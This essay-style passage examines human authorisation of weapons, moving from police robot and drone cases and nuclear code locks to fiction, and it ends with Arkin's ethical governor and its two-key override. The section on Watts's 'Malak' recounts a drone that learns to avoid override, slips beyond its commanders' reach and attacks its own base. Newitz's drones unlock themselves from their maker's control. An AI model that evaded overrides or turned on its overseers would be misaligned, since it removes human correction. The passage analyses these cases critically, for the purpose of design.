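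The lower figure reduces how certain she must be, but she still has to estimate *p*, which still means judging whether the object is a rifle or a pipe. A robot that stunned everyone at the 1 per cent level would also hit about a hundred harmless people for each dangerous one. If one stun in a thousand were fatal, it would kill roughly one innocent person for every ten saboteurs it stopped. These numbers are invented, but a weapon that rarely kills can still kill regularly if the rule for using it is loose enough.

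Whether the stun gun is an improvement therefore depends on what the sentry would have done without it. Stunning the man is clearly better than shooting him, but worse than switching on a floodlight and telling him to stand still. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger studied what happened after Chicago gave Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010, in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018). Taser use rose sharply, and at first it replaced other kinds of force only to a limited extent. Later, officers used other less lethal force somewhat less, and fewer of them were injured. But injuries to civilians didn't fall, and they found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

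The Chicago results come from human officers in a single city, and a robot might behave differently because it has less reason to be afraid and its owners could strictly limit its use of force. Still, the results count against the assumption that a stun weapon will mostly replace a gun. They are also consistent with King's Free Park, where people arrange to have each other stunned over a drinking fountain.

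### Who decides in real police cases

The armed police robots and drones in the best-known American cases have all been remote-controlled, so the dispute is about which people decide to use force and how much effort they should have to make before using it.

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, which killed him. The police chief, David Brown, had approved the plan. It was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. Because the robot was built for dealing with bombs, it had no milder setting and no lock on its use as a weapon, so permission came entirely from the chain of command.

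In November 2022 San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use them to carry explosives. Only a few of the most senior officers could authorise killing with a robot, whereas a patrol officer who faces an armed man needs nobody's permission to fire a pistol. One could defend the stricter rule for robots by arguing that an officer using one is usually in less danger and has more time to ask. A week later, after public protests, the board reversed itself and barred the lethal use of robots for the time being.

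A plan for a drone that would only stun people caused as much trouble. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced plans for a drone that could fire a Taser at a school attacker, with a human operator deciding when to fire. Axon's ethics board had already advised against a more limited trial by police. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, objecting among other things to the constant surveillance of schools the plan would involve, and Axon suspended the project within days. Having a human decide on each shot didn't address their objection to having the system in schools at all.

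Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, later took up the idea. Blad (2026) reports in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to test its drones with state money. The first, Deltona High School in Florida, was to have 39 drones for 1,700 students. When a teacher presses an alarm button, pilots in Austin, Texas, fly the drones out of boxes in the school's corridors. According to Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, the pilots work with a tactical commander, usually someone with hostage-rescue experience, and a colleague whose only job is to track the attacker. The company wants to reach an attacker within 15 seconds and disable him within 60.

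The pilots match their force to what the person is doing. If a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, they first use the drone's radio to try to persuade the child to put the gun down, a company official explained in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026). If the attacker is already shooting people, they go straight to ramming or pepper gel. The company says it doesn't use artificial intelligence to operate the drones, which people apparently find reassuring. Unlike a Dominator, the system has no score that could make a frightened hostage a target, but a pilot in Texas could still mistake one student for another.

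Ramming may not be a mild use of force. In *Photos*, a picture report on the company's drills in Texas, Hartman (2026) says the drones fly at up to 50 miles an hour indoors and can knock a punching dummy to the ground. A two-pound drone at that speed carries about twice the energy of a fast baseball pitch. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told Straight Arrow News that there was "a high risk of unintended consequences". Nobody had used the drones in a real shooting when Blad wrote in May 2026, so there is no record yet of how often they would stop an attacker or hit the wrong person.

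Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, reports that the company's employees will ask the police for permission to use force but will not wait for an answer in an emergency. This is close to an authorisation lock, except that the people it restricts can lift it themselves. A shooting in progress is an emergency, so in the situation the schools are getting the drones for, a pilot or commander in Austin would probably decide whether to use force before any police officer did.

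## Who counts as the human operator

The drone pilots in Texas and the police officers they ask for permission are all human, so a rule requiring only human approval would accept any of them. A lock needs to check something more specific than whether the approver is human.

Suppose the robot at the fuel depot takes orders from anyone who has the sergeant's key card. A thief with the card could tell it to fire. A fingerprint reader would keep the thief out but would still accept a sergeant the army had dismissed the week before, so the robot might also need to look up her rank. If her superiors feared that somebody would connect a computer program to the line, they might want proof that a human was answering. But they most want someone who will look at the picture and judge sensibly whether the man is carrying a rifle or a pipe. They check cards, fingerprints and ranks because these are easy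 to check and the people who pass usually have some judgement too.

A person can hold the card that authorises firing but lack the judgement to use it well, and several writers have built plots on that. The Dominators in *Psycho-Pass* lock or unlock mainly according to the person they are aimed at, whereas the weapons below respond according to who gives the order.

### A gun that works for one kind of person

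Iain M. Banks set many of his novels in the Culture, an advanced society of several interbred species and sentient machines. In his short story "A Gift from the Culture" (1987), a man called Wrobik lives in a foreign city and owes money to two gangsters, Kaddus and Cruizell. They offer to cancel his debt if he uses a gun to shoot down a spacecraft that is about to arrive. The gun works only for people who are biologically of the Culture, as Wrobik is, so the gangsters can't fire it themselves. He doesn't want to do it, but as Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews* recounts, he is afraid of what they will do to his boyfriend, Maust.

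The gun's lock stops both gangsters, Kaddus and Cruizell, from firing. It lets Wrobik fire because he is the kind of person its makers had in mind, but it doesn't check whether he wants to. The lock also puts him in danger, because if the gun worked for everyone, the gangsters could shoot down the ship themselves and would have no reason to threaten him or Maust.

The gun keeps talking about itself and how to use it, like an audio manual. It could in principle ask Wrobik why he is aiming at a ship, but his boyfriend is in danger, so he has every reason to give a reassuring answer.

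Wrobik could have claimed to have forgotten a secret code, but he can't use that excuse when the check is on his own biology.

### Code locks on nuclear weapons

Military planners have worried about people in Wrobik's position. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin lists who the code locks on American nuclear weapons are meant to stop, including terrorists, enemy countries, America's own allies, and American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure.

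The lock is officially called a *permissive action link*, or PAL, and it keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. An American design memo from January 1961 describes how a prototype would work. Engineers would bury a small decoder inside the bomb and run a cable from it to a socket they could reach from outside. A switch in the decoder would interrupt the arming circuits until the correct signal came through the cable. A thief could get around the lock only by taking the bomb apart and reassembling it. Some later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

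The allies were the original reason for the locks. Around 1960, American inspectors visited airfields in Europe where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, ready to take off. At a German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

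A PAL is a better guard than the sentry because the people who have the bomb don't need to have the code, and a crew without the code can't give it up under threat. Some locks divide the code between two people, each of whom knows only half. Wrobik lacks this protection because he carries everything the gun requires in his own body.

The president's codes prove to the military that the person giving the order is the president, and a separate code unlocks the bomb. The proof depends on who has the small card that carries the president's codes. Jimmy Carter's card reportedly went to the dry cleaner's in his clothes, and the FBI is said to have taken Ronald Reagan's along with his clothing after a gunman shot him in 1981.

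None of this tests whether the order is good. General Horace Wade served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Wade later said he used to worry that Power "was not stable" and could launch the force himself. A code lock can stop an unstable commander only if somebody else keeps the code from him, because it opens for anyone who has the code.

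Engineers have used the term "human intent" for one of the signals a nuclear weapon needs before it arms. The signal's pattern is so unusual that a fire or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce it. The signal therefore shows that somebody acted deliberately, but not why.

A code lock can't distinguish a crew with orders from a crew without them if its owners let every crew know the code. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that crews might not have the real codes in an emergency. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, which is not quite a denial that the code was eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with other controls on the use of nuclear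 weapons, but a code known to every crew would have the same flaw on either kind of lock.

PALs have had at least one clear success. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest stockpile of nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia controlled the locks and the command system, so Ukraine could not use the weapons. The locks would have had the same effect whether Ukraine's leaders were much wiser or much more reckless than Russia's.

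### A malicious man at the controls

In *Chappie* (2015), directed by Neill Blomkamp, the operator freely controls a weapon called the MOOSE through a helmet that picks up brain signals. Because a person controls the MOOSE remotely, it doesn't need a lock to keep a human involved. Its builder, the engineer Vincent Moore, thinks this makes it better than the Scouts, the much lighter autonomous robots that his rival Deon Wilson created and the Johannesburg police use. According to Christianity Today, Vincent argues that the MOOSE at least has morals because a human is in control, whereas Deon's robots have only software.

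The police prefer the Scouts, and Vincent is jealous. He uploads a virus that disables every Scout in the city, and criminals take over the streets. He then sends the MOOSE to kill Deon and Chappie, a Scout that Deon has given a mind. The head of the company has ordered Chappie's destruction, so Vincent has authority for part of the attack, though presumably not for killing Deon, his colleague. Moffett, a law lecturer, points out in *Do robots need rights?*, an article about the film, that the MOOSE's missiles and cluster bombs violate the principles of the laws of war. He adds that the scene is a reminder that human controllers can be a threat too.

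Vincent has a point that a human pilot can have morals, and with a decent pilot the MOOSE might well be safer than a Scout. But its conduct then depends on the morals of whoever is wearing the helmet. The film also doesn't show that robots with minds are safer than people. Chappie mostly tries to protect the people he lives with, as Moffett observes, but he also helps to rob an armoured car and beats Vincent almost to death.

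The film also has a lock, but it protects the Scouts' software, not their guns. Changing the software requires a device called the guard key. Deon takes the key after his boss forbids the experiment that creates Chappie, and Vincent later uses it to plant his virus. The key works for both engineers, whether their intentions are good or bad, and neither has permission for what he does with it.

### Soldiers with human minds and false information

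Ken MacLeod's trilogy *The Corporation Wars* (2016–17) is set in a solar system 24 light-years from Earth, where companies run by artificial intelligences (AIs) are preparing for human settlers. Some of their robots become self-aware and stop obeying. Hibbert explains in *The Corporation Wars*, a review of the first book, that the companies can't just send armed machines against these robots, because the AIs and ordinary robots are under a deep compulsion to let only humans, or uploaded copies of human minds, carry weapons in combat.

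In *The Corporation Wars*, no living humans are nearby, so the authorities revive some dead ones from recordings of their dying brains. The recruits fought on a losing side in a war on Earth a thousand years earlier, and a court convicted them of war crimes after they died. According to *Russell Letson Reviews The Corporation Wars*, they live in a convincing simulation of a planet between missions and enter humanoid robot bodies called frames for missions. If they die in battle, they wake up in the simulation.

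The fighters satisfy the rule, since a human mind controls each weapon. Hibbert notes that their operators can't directly alter their thoughts or loyalties. But the operators can easily lie to them about whom they are fighting for and what the enemy wants. A fighter can still kill the wrong people if everything she believes about the war is false. The sergeant at the depot would be in the same position if somebody sent her a picture of a different man who was clearly holding a rifle.

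Some of the recruits are lying too. They secretly belong to the Reaction, an authoritarian movement from the old war, and only pretend to cooperate. Apparently nobody has recognised them. So the operators have fighters who meet the requirement to be human but don't share the aims of the people who revived them.

The rule also excludes minds that aren't human. The rebel robots can discuss whether a law written for property still applies to them now that they are persons, but they didn't start out as humans, so the rule doesn't let them carry weapons. Hibbert's main complaint about the book is that its characters accept that certain others have no awareness merely because someone in authority says so. A lock that had to test for a mind would have a similar problem. There is no agreed way to detect one, so the lock would have to rely on where the mind came from or on somebody's word.

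In *AI and SF*, an essay that accompanied the first book, MacLeod remarks that science fiction thrives more on machines with purposes of their own than on people who use machines for terrible purposes. His trilogy has a less familiar arrangement, in which machines use people because only people may carry the guns. In *Ken MacLeod* (2024), an interview in Locus, he described the trilogy's AI as essentially friendly, so a machine apparently need not hate humans to use them in this way.

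### RoboCop and the man inside the machine

José Padilha's *RoboCop* (2014) opens in Tehran in 2028, where American robots are on patrol. A boy whose father has just died confronts them with a kitchen knife, and a heavy two-legged robot called ED-209 shoots him dead. No person authorises the shot. *'RoboCop' hits the right messages*, a review by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons, reports that the machine reads the boy's intentions as "revenge".

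*Does a Lack of Empathy Make You More Efficient?* (Mind Matters, 2024) blames the killing on the robot's inability to tell a terrorist from a teenager who couldn't hurt it. But the robot may have been right about the boy's motive, since he had just lost his father and may well have wanted revenge. Its mistake was to treat him as a threat when his kitchen knife could hardly have scratched it.

Paul Verhoeven's original *RoboCop* (1987) also has an ED-209 that kills the wrong person. At a demonstration in a company boardroom, a young executive points a pistol at the machine at his boss's request. It orders him to drop the gun, and he does. The machine continues its countdown as if he were still armed, then shoots him while technicians struggle to shut it down.

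Everyone in the boardroom can see that the man has dropped his gun, so he would have lived if the robot had needed one of them to approve the shot. The same requirement might not have saved the boy in Tehran, where the machine seems to be working as intended. An American general in the film defends the technology as militarily "invaluable", and an officer who agreed with him might have approved the shot.

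At home, the Dreyfus Act bans such robots. Its sponsor, Senator Hubert Dreyfus, is named in homage to a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, according to KNKX's *Deconstructing The Philosophies Of 'RoboCop'* (2014). The senator says that 72 per cent of Americans won't accept a robot pulling the trigger. In Popular Science's *You Have Already Complied*, Padilha explained the Act's reasoning that only a conscious being who knows what it feels like to be human may take a life, because only such a being can understand what that means.

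The ban costs OmniCorp, which makes the robots, an enormous market. Its lawyers complain that the Act has no loopholes, but its chief executive, Raymond Sellars, finds one. If the law requires a human being with feelings to pull the trigger, the company can put a man inside the machine, as Padilha told ArtsBeatLA in *“RoboCop” remake delivers on all fronts*.

Sellars can use a gap in the Act's reasoning. The Act requires a mind that can understand what death means, because someone who doesn't know this can't take it into account. But it doesn't require that mind to think about death before firing, and someone who understands death may not do so.

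Padilha also gave a more practical reason for wanting a human there, in an interview quoted in the campaign's review. He said that a policeman who finds an order problematic "can say no", whereas with a machine "there's nobody to say anything". He told Sciretta the same about soldiers given absurd orders, in *'RoboCop' Director José Padilha Fights For Smarter Stories In Hollywood*. On this view, a human is useful mainly because they can refuse. But Padilha doesn't think that all humans keep this ability. In Den of Geek's *Jose Padilha interview*, he talks about soldiers and police squads whose training stops them from thinking critically about violence, until they behave like machines. A government that wanted obedient killers could therefore get some of that obedience through training, without robots.

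OmniCorp goes further by making the human part of the robot. He is Alex Murphy, a Detroit detective almost killed by a car bomb. Dennett Norton, the company's leading scientist, saves Murphy's brain, heart, lungs, right hand and most of his face, and builds a robot body around them. In a training test, Murphy shoots as accurately as a robot but slightly more slowly. Mind Matters points out that Sellars doesn't need to care about the delay, since he could tell a nervous public that a man naturally wrestles with his emotions before he pulls a trigger. Sellars still insists that Murphy match the robots' speed.

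Norton's solution is to let software take control whenever Murphy's visor comes down for a fight, and nobody tells Murphy. Padilha told Den of Geek that Murphy is then "just along for the ride". The implants that carry commands from his brain to his body also send back signals that make him feel that whatever the software does was his own idea.

With the visor down, Murphy is an autonomous weapon. The campaign's review calls him in effect a "military-enhanced human", while Popular Science calls him an autonomous drone, and each description fits him part of the time. An inspector would have trouble telling which one applied by questioning him. If Senator Dreyfus asked him under oath whether he had decided to fire, Murphy would say yes, and a lie detector would not help because he would believe it.

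Padilha told ArtsBeatLA that when a police officer kills a child by mistake, a court can try and punish the officer, but when a robot does it, nobody knows whether to blame the supplier, the manufacturer or the programmer. Murphy gives OmniCorp a way to avoid blame. He is a man, so a court could try him for the software's mistake, and he would probably think he deserved it.

Charles Higgins, a neuroscientist at the University of Arizona, told Popular Science that researchers had already steered rats left and right by stimulating their brains to give them pleasure. He thought the film's cyborg, including the mind control, was technically feasible by 2028. Making a detective believe he has chosen to shoot somebody is still much harder than steering a rat.

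Just before Murphy's first public appearance, technicians load the city's criminal records into his brain. He sees the attack on himself and has a seizure. To get him in front of the press, Norton lowers the dopamine in his brain until he can hardly feel anything. If the Dreyfus Act requires someone with feelings, it is doubtful that Murphy still qualifies. He was accepted as human enough for the Act before Norton changed his brain chemistry, and nobody tests him again. At the event, he recognises a wanted man in the crowd and arrests him, and the public is delighted.

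The Senate votes to repeal the Act. By then Murphy has begun to overcome his programming, after his wife finds him in the street and tells him their son is in trouble. No test on Murphy exposes the deception. The president vetoes the repeal because Norton, who designed the system, testifies about what he did.

Both films also have a restriction that protects the company's leaders. In the 2014 film, Murphy's programming stops him from harming OmniCorp's top executives, and he has to overcome it by sheer will to shoot Sellars. In the 1987 film, a secret directive stops RoboCop from acting against any senior executive of the company, including the villain, Dick Jones. The directive depends on rank rather than guilt, so when Jones takes the company's chairman hostage and the chairman fires him, RoboCop can immediately shoot Jones.

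### What a lock can and cannot check

A lock can check a code, a fingerprint or a rank, and it can require two people to answer separately. It can also check some circumstances. A nuclear missile's warhead, for instance, arms only after its sensors register the acceleration, free fall and deceleration of a real flight, so a thief who has the warhead but not the missile can't set it off.

It is harder to check that a human made the decision. A sensor could detect a human hand on the trigger or a living brain behind it, but Murphy would pass both tests. Investigators would need to examine everything that connects the person to the gun, including the software, and do it again after every change. They could reasonably do this in a workshop, but a lock couldn't do it just before a shot.

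It also can't do much about threats and lies, though designers could make them less effective. They could give the operator a second code that leaves the gun locked and secretly calls for help, which would be useful to Wrobik if help could reach Maust before the gangsters did. They could give the sergeant a camera separate from the robot's, so that anyone trying to deceive her would have to tamper with both pictures.

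Good judgement is the hardest quality to check. To check whether the sergeant was right to say yes, the lock would need its own reliable way to tell a rifle from a pipe. If it had one, the army would have little need to ask her what the man was carrying. The engineers in "Watchbird" had much the same trouble defining murder.

The army could still test her beforehand by showing her a hundred old pictures for which it knew the answers, and take her off the job if she approved shooting too many civilians. This would remove some careless people who would pass a check on rank. But she would take the test knowing that nobody could die, and perhaps well rested. On the night itself she might be frightened or under threat, or might fall into *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The lock could confirm that she was the woman who had passed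 the test, but not that she was judging as well as she had then.

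## Robots that hesitate, object and are overruled

Requiring a sergeant's permission doesn't ensure that she judges well, so a designer might also let the robot veto a shot when it calculates that she is about to kill the wrong person. A commander who still wants to fire then needs an override. In Peter Watts's short story *Malak* (2010), a military drone gains a veto and its commanders keep overriding it.

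### A drone learns to count civilians

The drone, Azrael, patrols mostly over Afghanistan and labels friendly forces Green, neutrals Blue and enemies Red. It isn't conscious, and at first the screams of burning bystanders mean nothing to it. Technicians at its base, which the story calls Heaven, install new code that slows its reflexes by an average of 430 milliseconds. One of them jokes that a killer with a conscience is just what they need.

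On Azrael's next mission, each Blue it expects to kill now reduces the value of an attack. Before it fires, it adds up these reductions, and the total exceeds the value of the targets. It attacks anyway, because the total does not yet affect its decisions. Afterwards it counts the dead and compares the number with its prediction. It repeats this for ten days, pooling its results with those of three other drones, until its predictions are consistently within 18 per cent of the damage it observes.

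This is a sensible way to test an estimate before relying on it, although civilians die throughout. The test shows that Azrael can predict how many people an attack will kill, but not that it gives their deaths the right weight.

One night, with its communications jammed, Azrael dives at an enemy hovercraft parked among some flimsy buildings. It counts 34 people, seven of them under 120 centimetres tall, which under its rules suggests a vulnerable neutral. Seven more people lie in a medical tent within ten metres of the hovercraft. The expected harm now exceeds the expected gain, and Azrael flies over without firing. It has never made such a decision before, so it checks itself for a fault and finds that the testing phase is over and that it has earned "the power of veto".

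When the satellite link returns, Azrael sends its analysis to Heaven. Heaven takes several seconds to answer, much longer than a computer would need, so a person is presumably deciding. Heaven orders it to re-engage. Azrael repeats that the collateral damage is unacceptable, and Heaven replies, "Override. Re-engage. Confirm." Azrael confirms and goes back to attack.

The commander may know something that Azrael doesn't, such as who is in the hovercraft, but nobody gives a reason. The veto at least made somebody look at the attack before it happened. Azrael has no authorisation lock and normally attacks without asking, and it would have destroyed the hovercraft that night if fewer civilians had been nearby. In the story, the United Nations insists on keeping humans in ultimate control, but during attacks they are shown using that control only to restart one that the machine has stopped.

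### Why it hesitates only before sparing people

Heaven overrules several more of Azrael's aborts and lets others stand, but it never overrules a decision to attack. Azrael begins to hesitate for a split second before aborting an attack, but not before carrying one out.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose Azrael aborts 100 attacks and carries out another 100, and its commanders overrule 30 of the aborts and none of the attacks. From this record, it estimates the chance that they will contradict it:

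- after an abort, 30/100 = 0.3
- after an attack, 0/100 = 0

If the robot rechecks each decision for one second multiplied by this chance, it will pause for 0.3 seconds before every abort and not at all before an attack, although nobody has told it to treat them differently.

A machine that also learned which decision to prefer would change more. If it gained 1 point for each decision that stood and lost 1 for each that its commanders overruled, aborting would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points and attacking would average 1. If nothing else affected its choices, it would soon stop aborting. Azrael still counts civilian deaths against an attack, which is probably why it keeps aborting attacks, though more slowly.

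Even a conscientious commander could produce this lopsided record. An abort usually leaves the target alive, so he can reverse it a minute later, but he can't reverse an attack after the people are dead. Suppose 20 of the 100 attacks were mistakes by his own standards. Azrael's record of mistaken attacks would still be zero, because nobody in the story reviews the attacks and enters the results. If somebody did, the two figures would be 0.3 and 0.2, and Azrael would hesitate before both kinds of decision.

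Marut, another drone with the new software, tries to abort an attack but hesitates because it expects Heaven to overrule it. An anti-aircraft laser destroys it before it fires a shot. Two drones without the software survive unharmed. Part of the trouble was how commanders had responded to drones with a conscience, but an army could easily conclude that the conscience itself makes a drone worse at fighting.

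Azrael also learns, though nobody intended it, to treat screaming as a sign of failure, because wounded people scream most often after attacks that kill many civilians, especially attacks that Heaven has forced through. Later the drone sets fire to a cave from which somebody has been sending false commands, and some of the burning people who stagger out are the height of children. Azrael already counts the badly wounded as dead, so killing them at once will stop the screaming without adding to the mission's death toll. It shoots them, and headquarters makes no comment.

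The technicians who examine Azrael between missions check whether its answers are correct but not how it reaches them. A drone that attacks less because it counts civilian deaths could pass the same tests as one that dislikes screams, even though the two would behave differently outside the cave.

### How its commanders become targets

By the end of the story, Azrael is flying over a ruined town where almost all of the two or three hundred civilians are dead. It goes through its rules again, and two matter most. The first requires it to abort an attack if expected collateral damage exceeds the expected payoff, unless somebody overrides it. The second reclassifies as Red anyone who attacks six or more Blues.

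Neither rule mentions mutiny, but together they lead to one:

1. Azrael calculates that an attack would cost more than it is worth, and aborts.
2. A commander, who is Green, overrides the abort.
3. Azrael attacks, and the attack hits six or more Blues.
4. Azrael can't distinguish between attacking people, causing an attack on them and overriding an abort, so it counts the commander as the attacker.
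5. The commander is therefore Red, and Azrael's job is to destroy Reds.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. A court might well agree that an officer who orders a massacre is responsible for it. But it would also ask whether the attack was lawful, what the officer knew and whether he had a good reason. Azrael's second rule leaves all of this out. The threshold of six seems to exist so that the drones can ignore brawls and family violence among neutrals, and whoever set it probably never thought of applying it to their own side.

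Watts doesn't pursue this, but the rule could also make Azrael Red, since Azrael fired the weapons. Blaming the commander might excuse Azrael for the attacks he forced it to make, but not for the ones it made on its own before it had a veto.

The first rule still allows a commander to stop or restart an attack with an override. Azrael has never received an override while flying close to the ground, so it flies to Heaven a few metres above the desert with a small nuclear bomb. The whole base now appears on its map as Red. In an earlier scene, Azrael counted everyone inside a building as Red by default because the building was officially labelled hostile, and it may be doing the same to its own base. The story doesn't explain how Azrael counts the people in the town next to the base.

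Watts told the magazine Lightspeed that the drone never "rebels" and that he wanted to avoid the cliché of an AI that transcends its program. That fits how Azrael picks its target. It fits the drone's route less well, because a soldier who switched off his radio before an attack so that no one could call him back would hardly be called obedient. Watts later wrote "Collateral", in which a human soldier becomes more like a machine, as the story's mirror image.

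*International Law and Literature*, a post on Opinio Juris, a blog for international lawyers, interprets the story as being about whether anyone can write ethics into code. The plot depends on a narrower problem, a rule that doesn't define who has attacked whom. A programmer could fix it with one line stating that an authorised override never changes a commander's colour. That would save the base, but the commanders could still order the attacks on civilians that started the trouble.

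### Drones that refuse to kill anyone

The drones in Annalee Newitz's story *Drones Don’t Kill People*, which Lightspeed also published, do replace their rules. The story begins in Istanbul in 2089, where a team of five drones is watching a professor who opposes the government's war. One evening his daughter asks why people at her parents' meetings get so angry, and mentions two other people under surveillance. The drones can't agree on whether this counts as intelligence. They are programmed to pass unclear cases to a human, so they do.

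Five days later, they receive an order to kill the professor and make it look like a kitchen fire. They conclude that a fire will be plausible only when he is at home with his family, so they shoot all four during a card game. The girl dodges the first shot and screams for five seconds before the narrator kills her.

Referring an unclear case to a person might be a safeguard for a single shot, but here the drones ask only whether a conversation is relevant, and the person who receives it can use it to choose a target. Nobody asks the drones about the killing, and their software doesn't let them consider whether it is right. The drones themselves decide that the family must die too.

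The video of these deaths keeps reappearing in the drones' memory however often they erase it. They report it as a bug, but no human reads the report. While looking for a solution, they learn from an online forum how to "unlock" themselves. The word means almost the opposite of what it means in a story about an authorisation lock, because Newitz's locked drones kill on command and unlocking removes the manufacturer's control over them.

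At first the unlocked drones can't decide anything. They install a researcher's ethics software, which models the results of each option and looks for the one that most benefits others. They also find the old slogan of America's National Rifle Association, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", and conclude that the killers in Istanbul were the people who programmed them. Ned, the police robot in "Arm of the Law", used similar reasoning to explain why he could obey an order to handcuff somebody, but Newitz's drones use it to explain why they should stop obeying. The drones may have misunderstood the slogan, since Newitz enjoys speculating in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, an interview about the story, about how drones might misinterpret human history for their own political needs.

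In 2097 the drones' new owners, the Russian mafia, order them to kill a reforming politician in Budapest. The drones find no possible future in which the killing would benefit others. They also expect their owners to wipe their minds if they refuse, so they start a public uprising of drones and humans and announce that they will no longer kill people.

Azrael follows its old rules and sets out to kill its commanders, whereas Newitz's drones change their rules and attack nobody. But their refusal doesn't end the violence, because the Budapest police use old-fashioned rifles and the manufacturer sends still-locked drones against the crowd in San Francisco. The drones also refuse to kill for anyone, so a country under invasion couldn't use them to fight any more than the mafia could. An army that wants a robot to refuse a massacre but still defend a town needs one that refuses only some orders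 to kill.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build such a veto in the years just before Watts's story appeared. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. Between 2007 and 2009, his team designed an "ethical governor" and tested a prototype on simulated drones.

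The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It lets the weapon fire only if

λ ≥ τ, F = 0, O ≥ 1 and D ≤ L(m).

λ is the robot's certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and τ is the minimum certainty the mission requires. F is the number of prohibitions the attack would break, and O is the number of obligations that call for it. D is the expected collateral damage, and L(m) is the most the system allows for a target whose military importance is m, on a scale from 1 to 5.

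The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's orders. One applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The obligations come from the mission's orders, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys. A robot with no obligation to fire must hold its fire even if nothing forbids the attack. Azrael, by contrast, attacks any hostile target unless the attack would do too much harm.

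The governor estimates the damage each weapon would do from different release points, rejects any that would break a prohibition and looks for the one that would do the least harm. In the prototype, a guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy but endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and endangered them within 20 feet. The governor allowed no collateral damage for a target of importance 1 and a high level for a target of importance 5. Arkin's team made up all these figures for the demonstration.

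In one simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral. The attack software proposes to bomb them, but the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In a similar real case in 2006, the American military decided not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another simulation, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings, but the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

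The taxi example shows that the governor's job is to keep killing within the law, which accepts some civilian deaths. Its decisions also depend heavily on the numbers people enter. If an officer had given the convoy an importance of 1, the same software would have had to let the convoy go.

The governor doesn't work if the robot misidentifies its target. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that soldiers might not wear uniforms and that even humans struggle to tell them from civilians. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption and argued that it would eventually be possible. At the depot, a governor would protect the plumber if the robot was unsure about his pipe, but not if it was confident that the pipe was a rifle.

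### Two keys to fire, one to stop

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, asked whether such a robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. Their answer was "an unequivocal yes". They also described how people could overrule it. The override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Can the weapon fire? |
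|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | No | No |
| Don't fire | Yes | Yes |
| Fire | No | Yes |
| Fire | Yes | No |

Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must send separate coded authorisations to make the weapon fire against the governor's advice. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person alone can stop an attack immediately, without reading anything first.

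The commander in "Malak" gets his attack with one short message. In Arkin's design, he would need a colleague's help and would know that lawyers would read about it. Even so, Arkin and colleagues recommended against using the override in general and suggested it might be wiser to leave it out, because the system could then err only by failing to fire.

In a literal version of the table, two refusals could cancel out and allow the weapon to fire. This could happen if the operator used the override to stop an attack and, a second later, the governor detected a child and withdrew its permission. The two-key rule should prevent this if the machine applies it again whenever the governor changes its decision.

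The design is also meant to record who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, then reads and accepts each obligation for the mission and any prohibitions that have changed since that training. The operator authorises the mission by typing his or her name. This was a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by an autonomous robot. Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, had already called this kind of problem a *responsibility gap* in 2004. Investigators can use the typed name to identify whom to question, but it is less clear that the operator could have foreseen what the robot would do, especially after clicking through a long list of rules.

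Arkin and colleagues tried the system with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user, and it displayed the right warnings. The trial did not test whether the warnings would change anyone's mind.

They also kept machine learning out of the ethical parts of the robot. One component could adjust the rules after a bad outcome, but people could inspect every change, and none could take effect during a mission. Azrael's habit of hesitating before aborts could not have developed unnoticed in such a system. But a fixed list of rules can't cover a situation that its writers didn't imagine.

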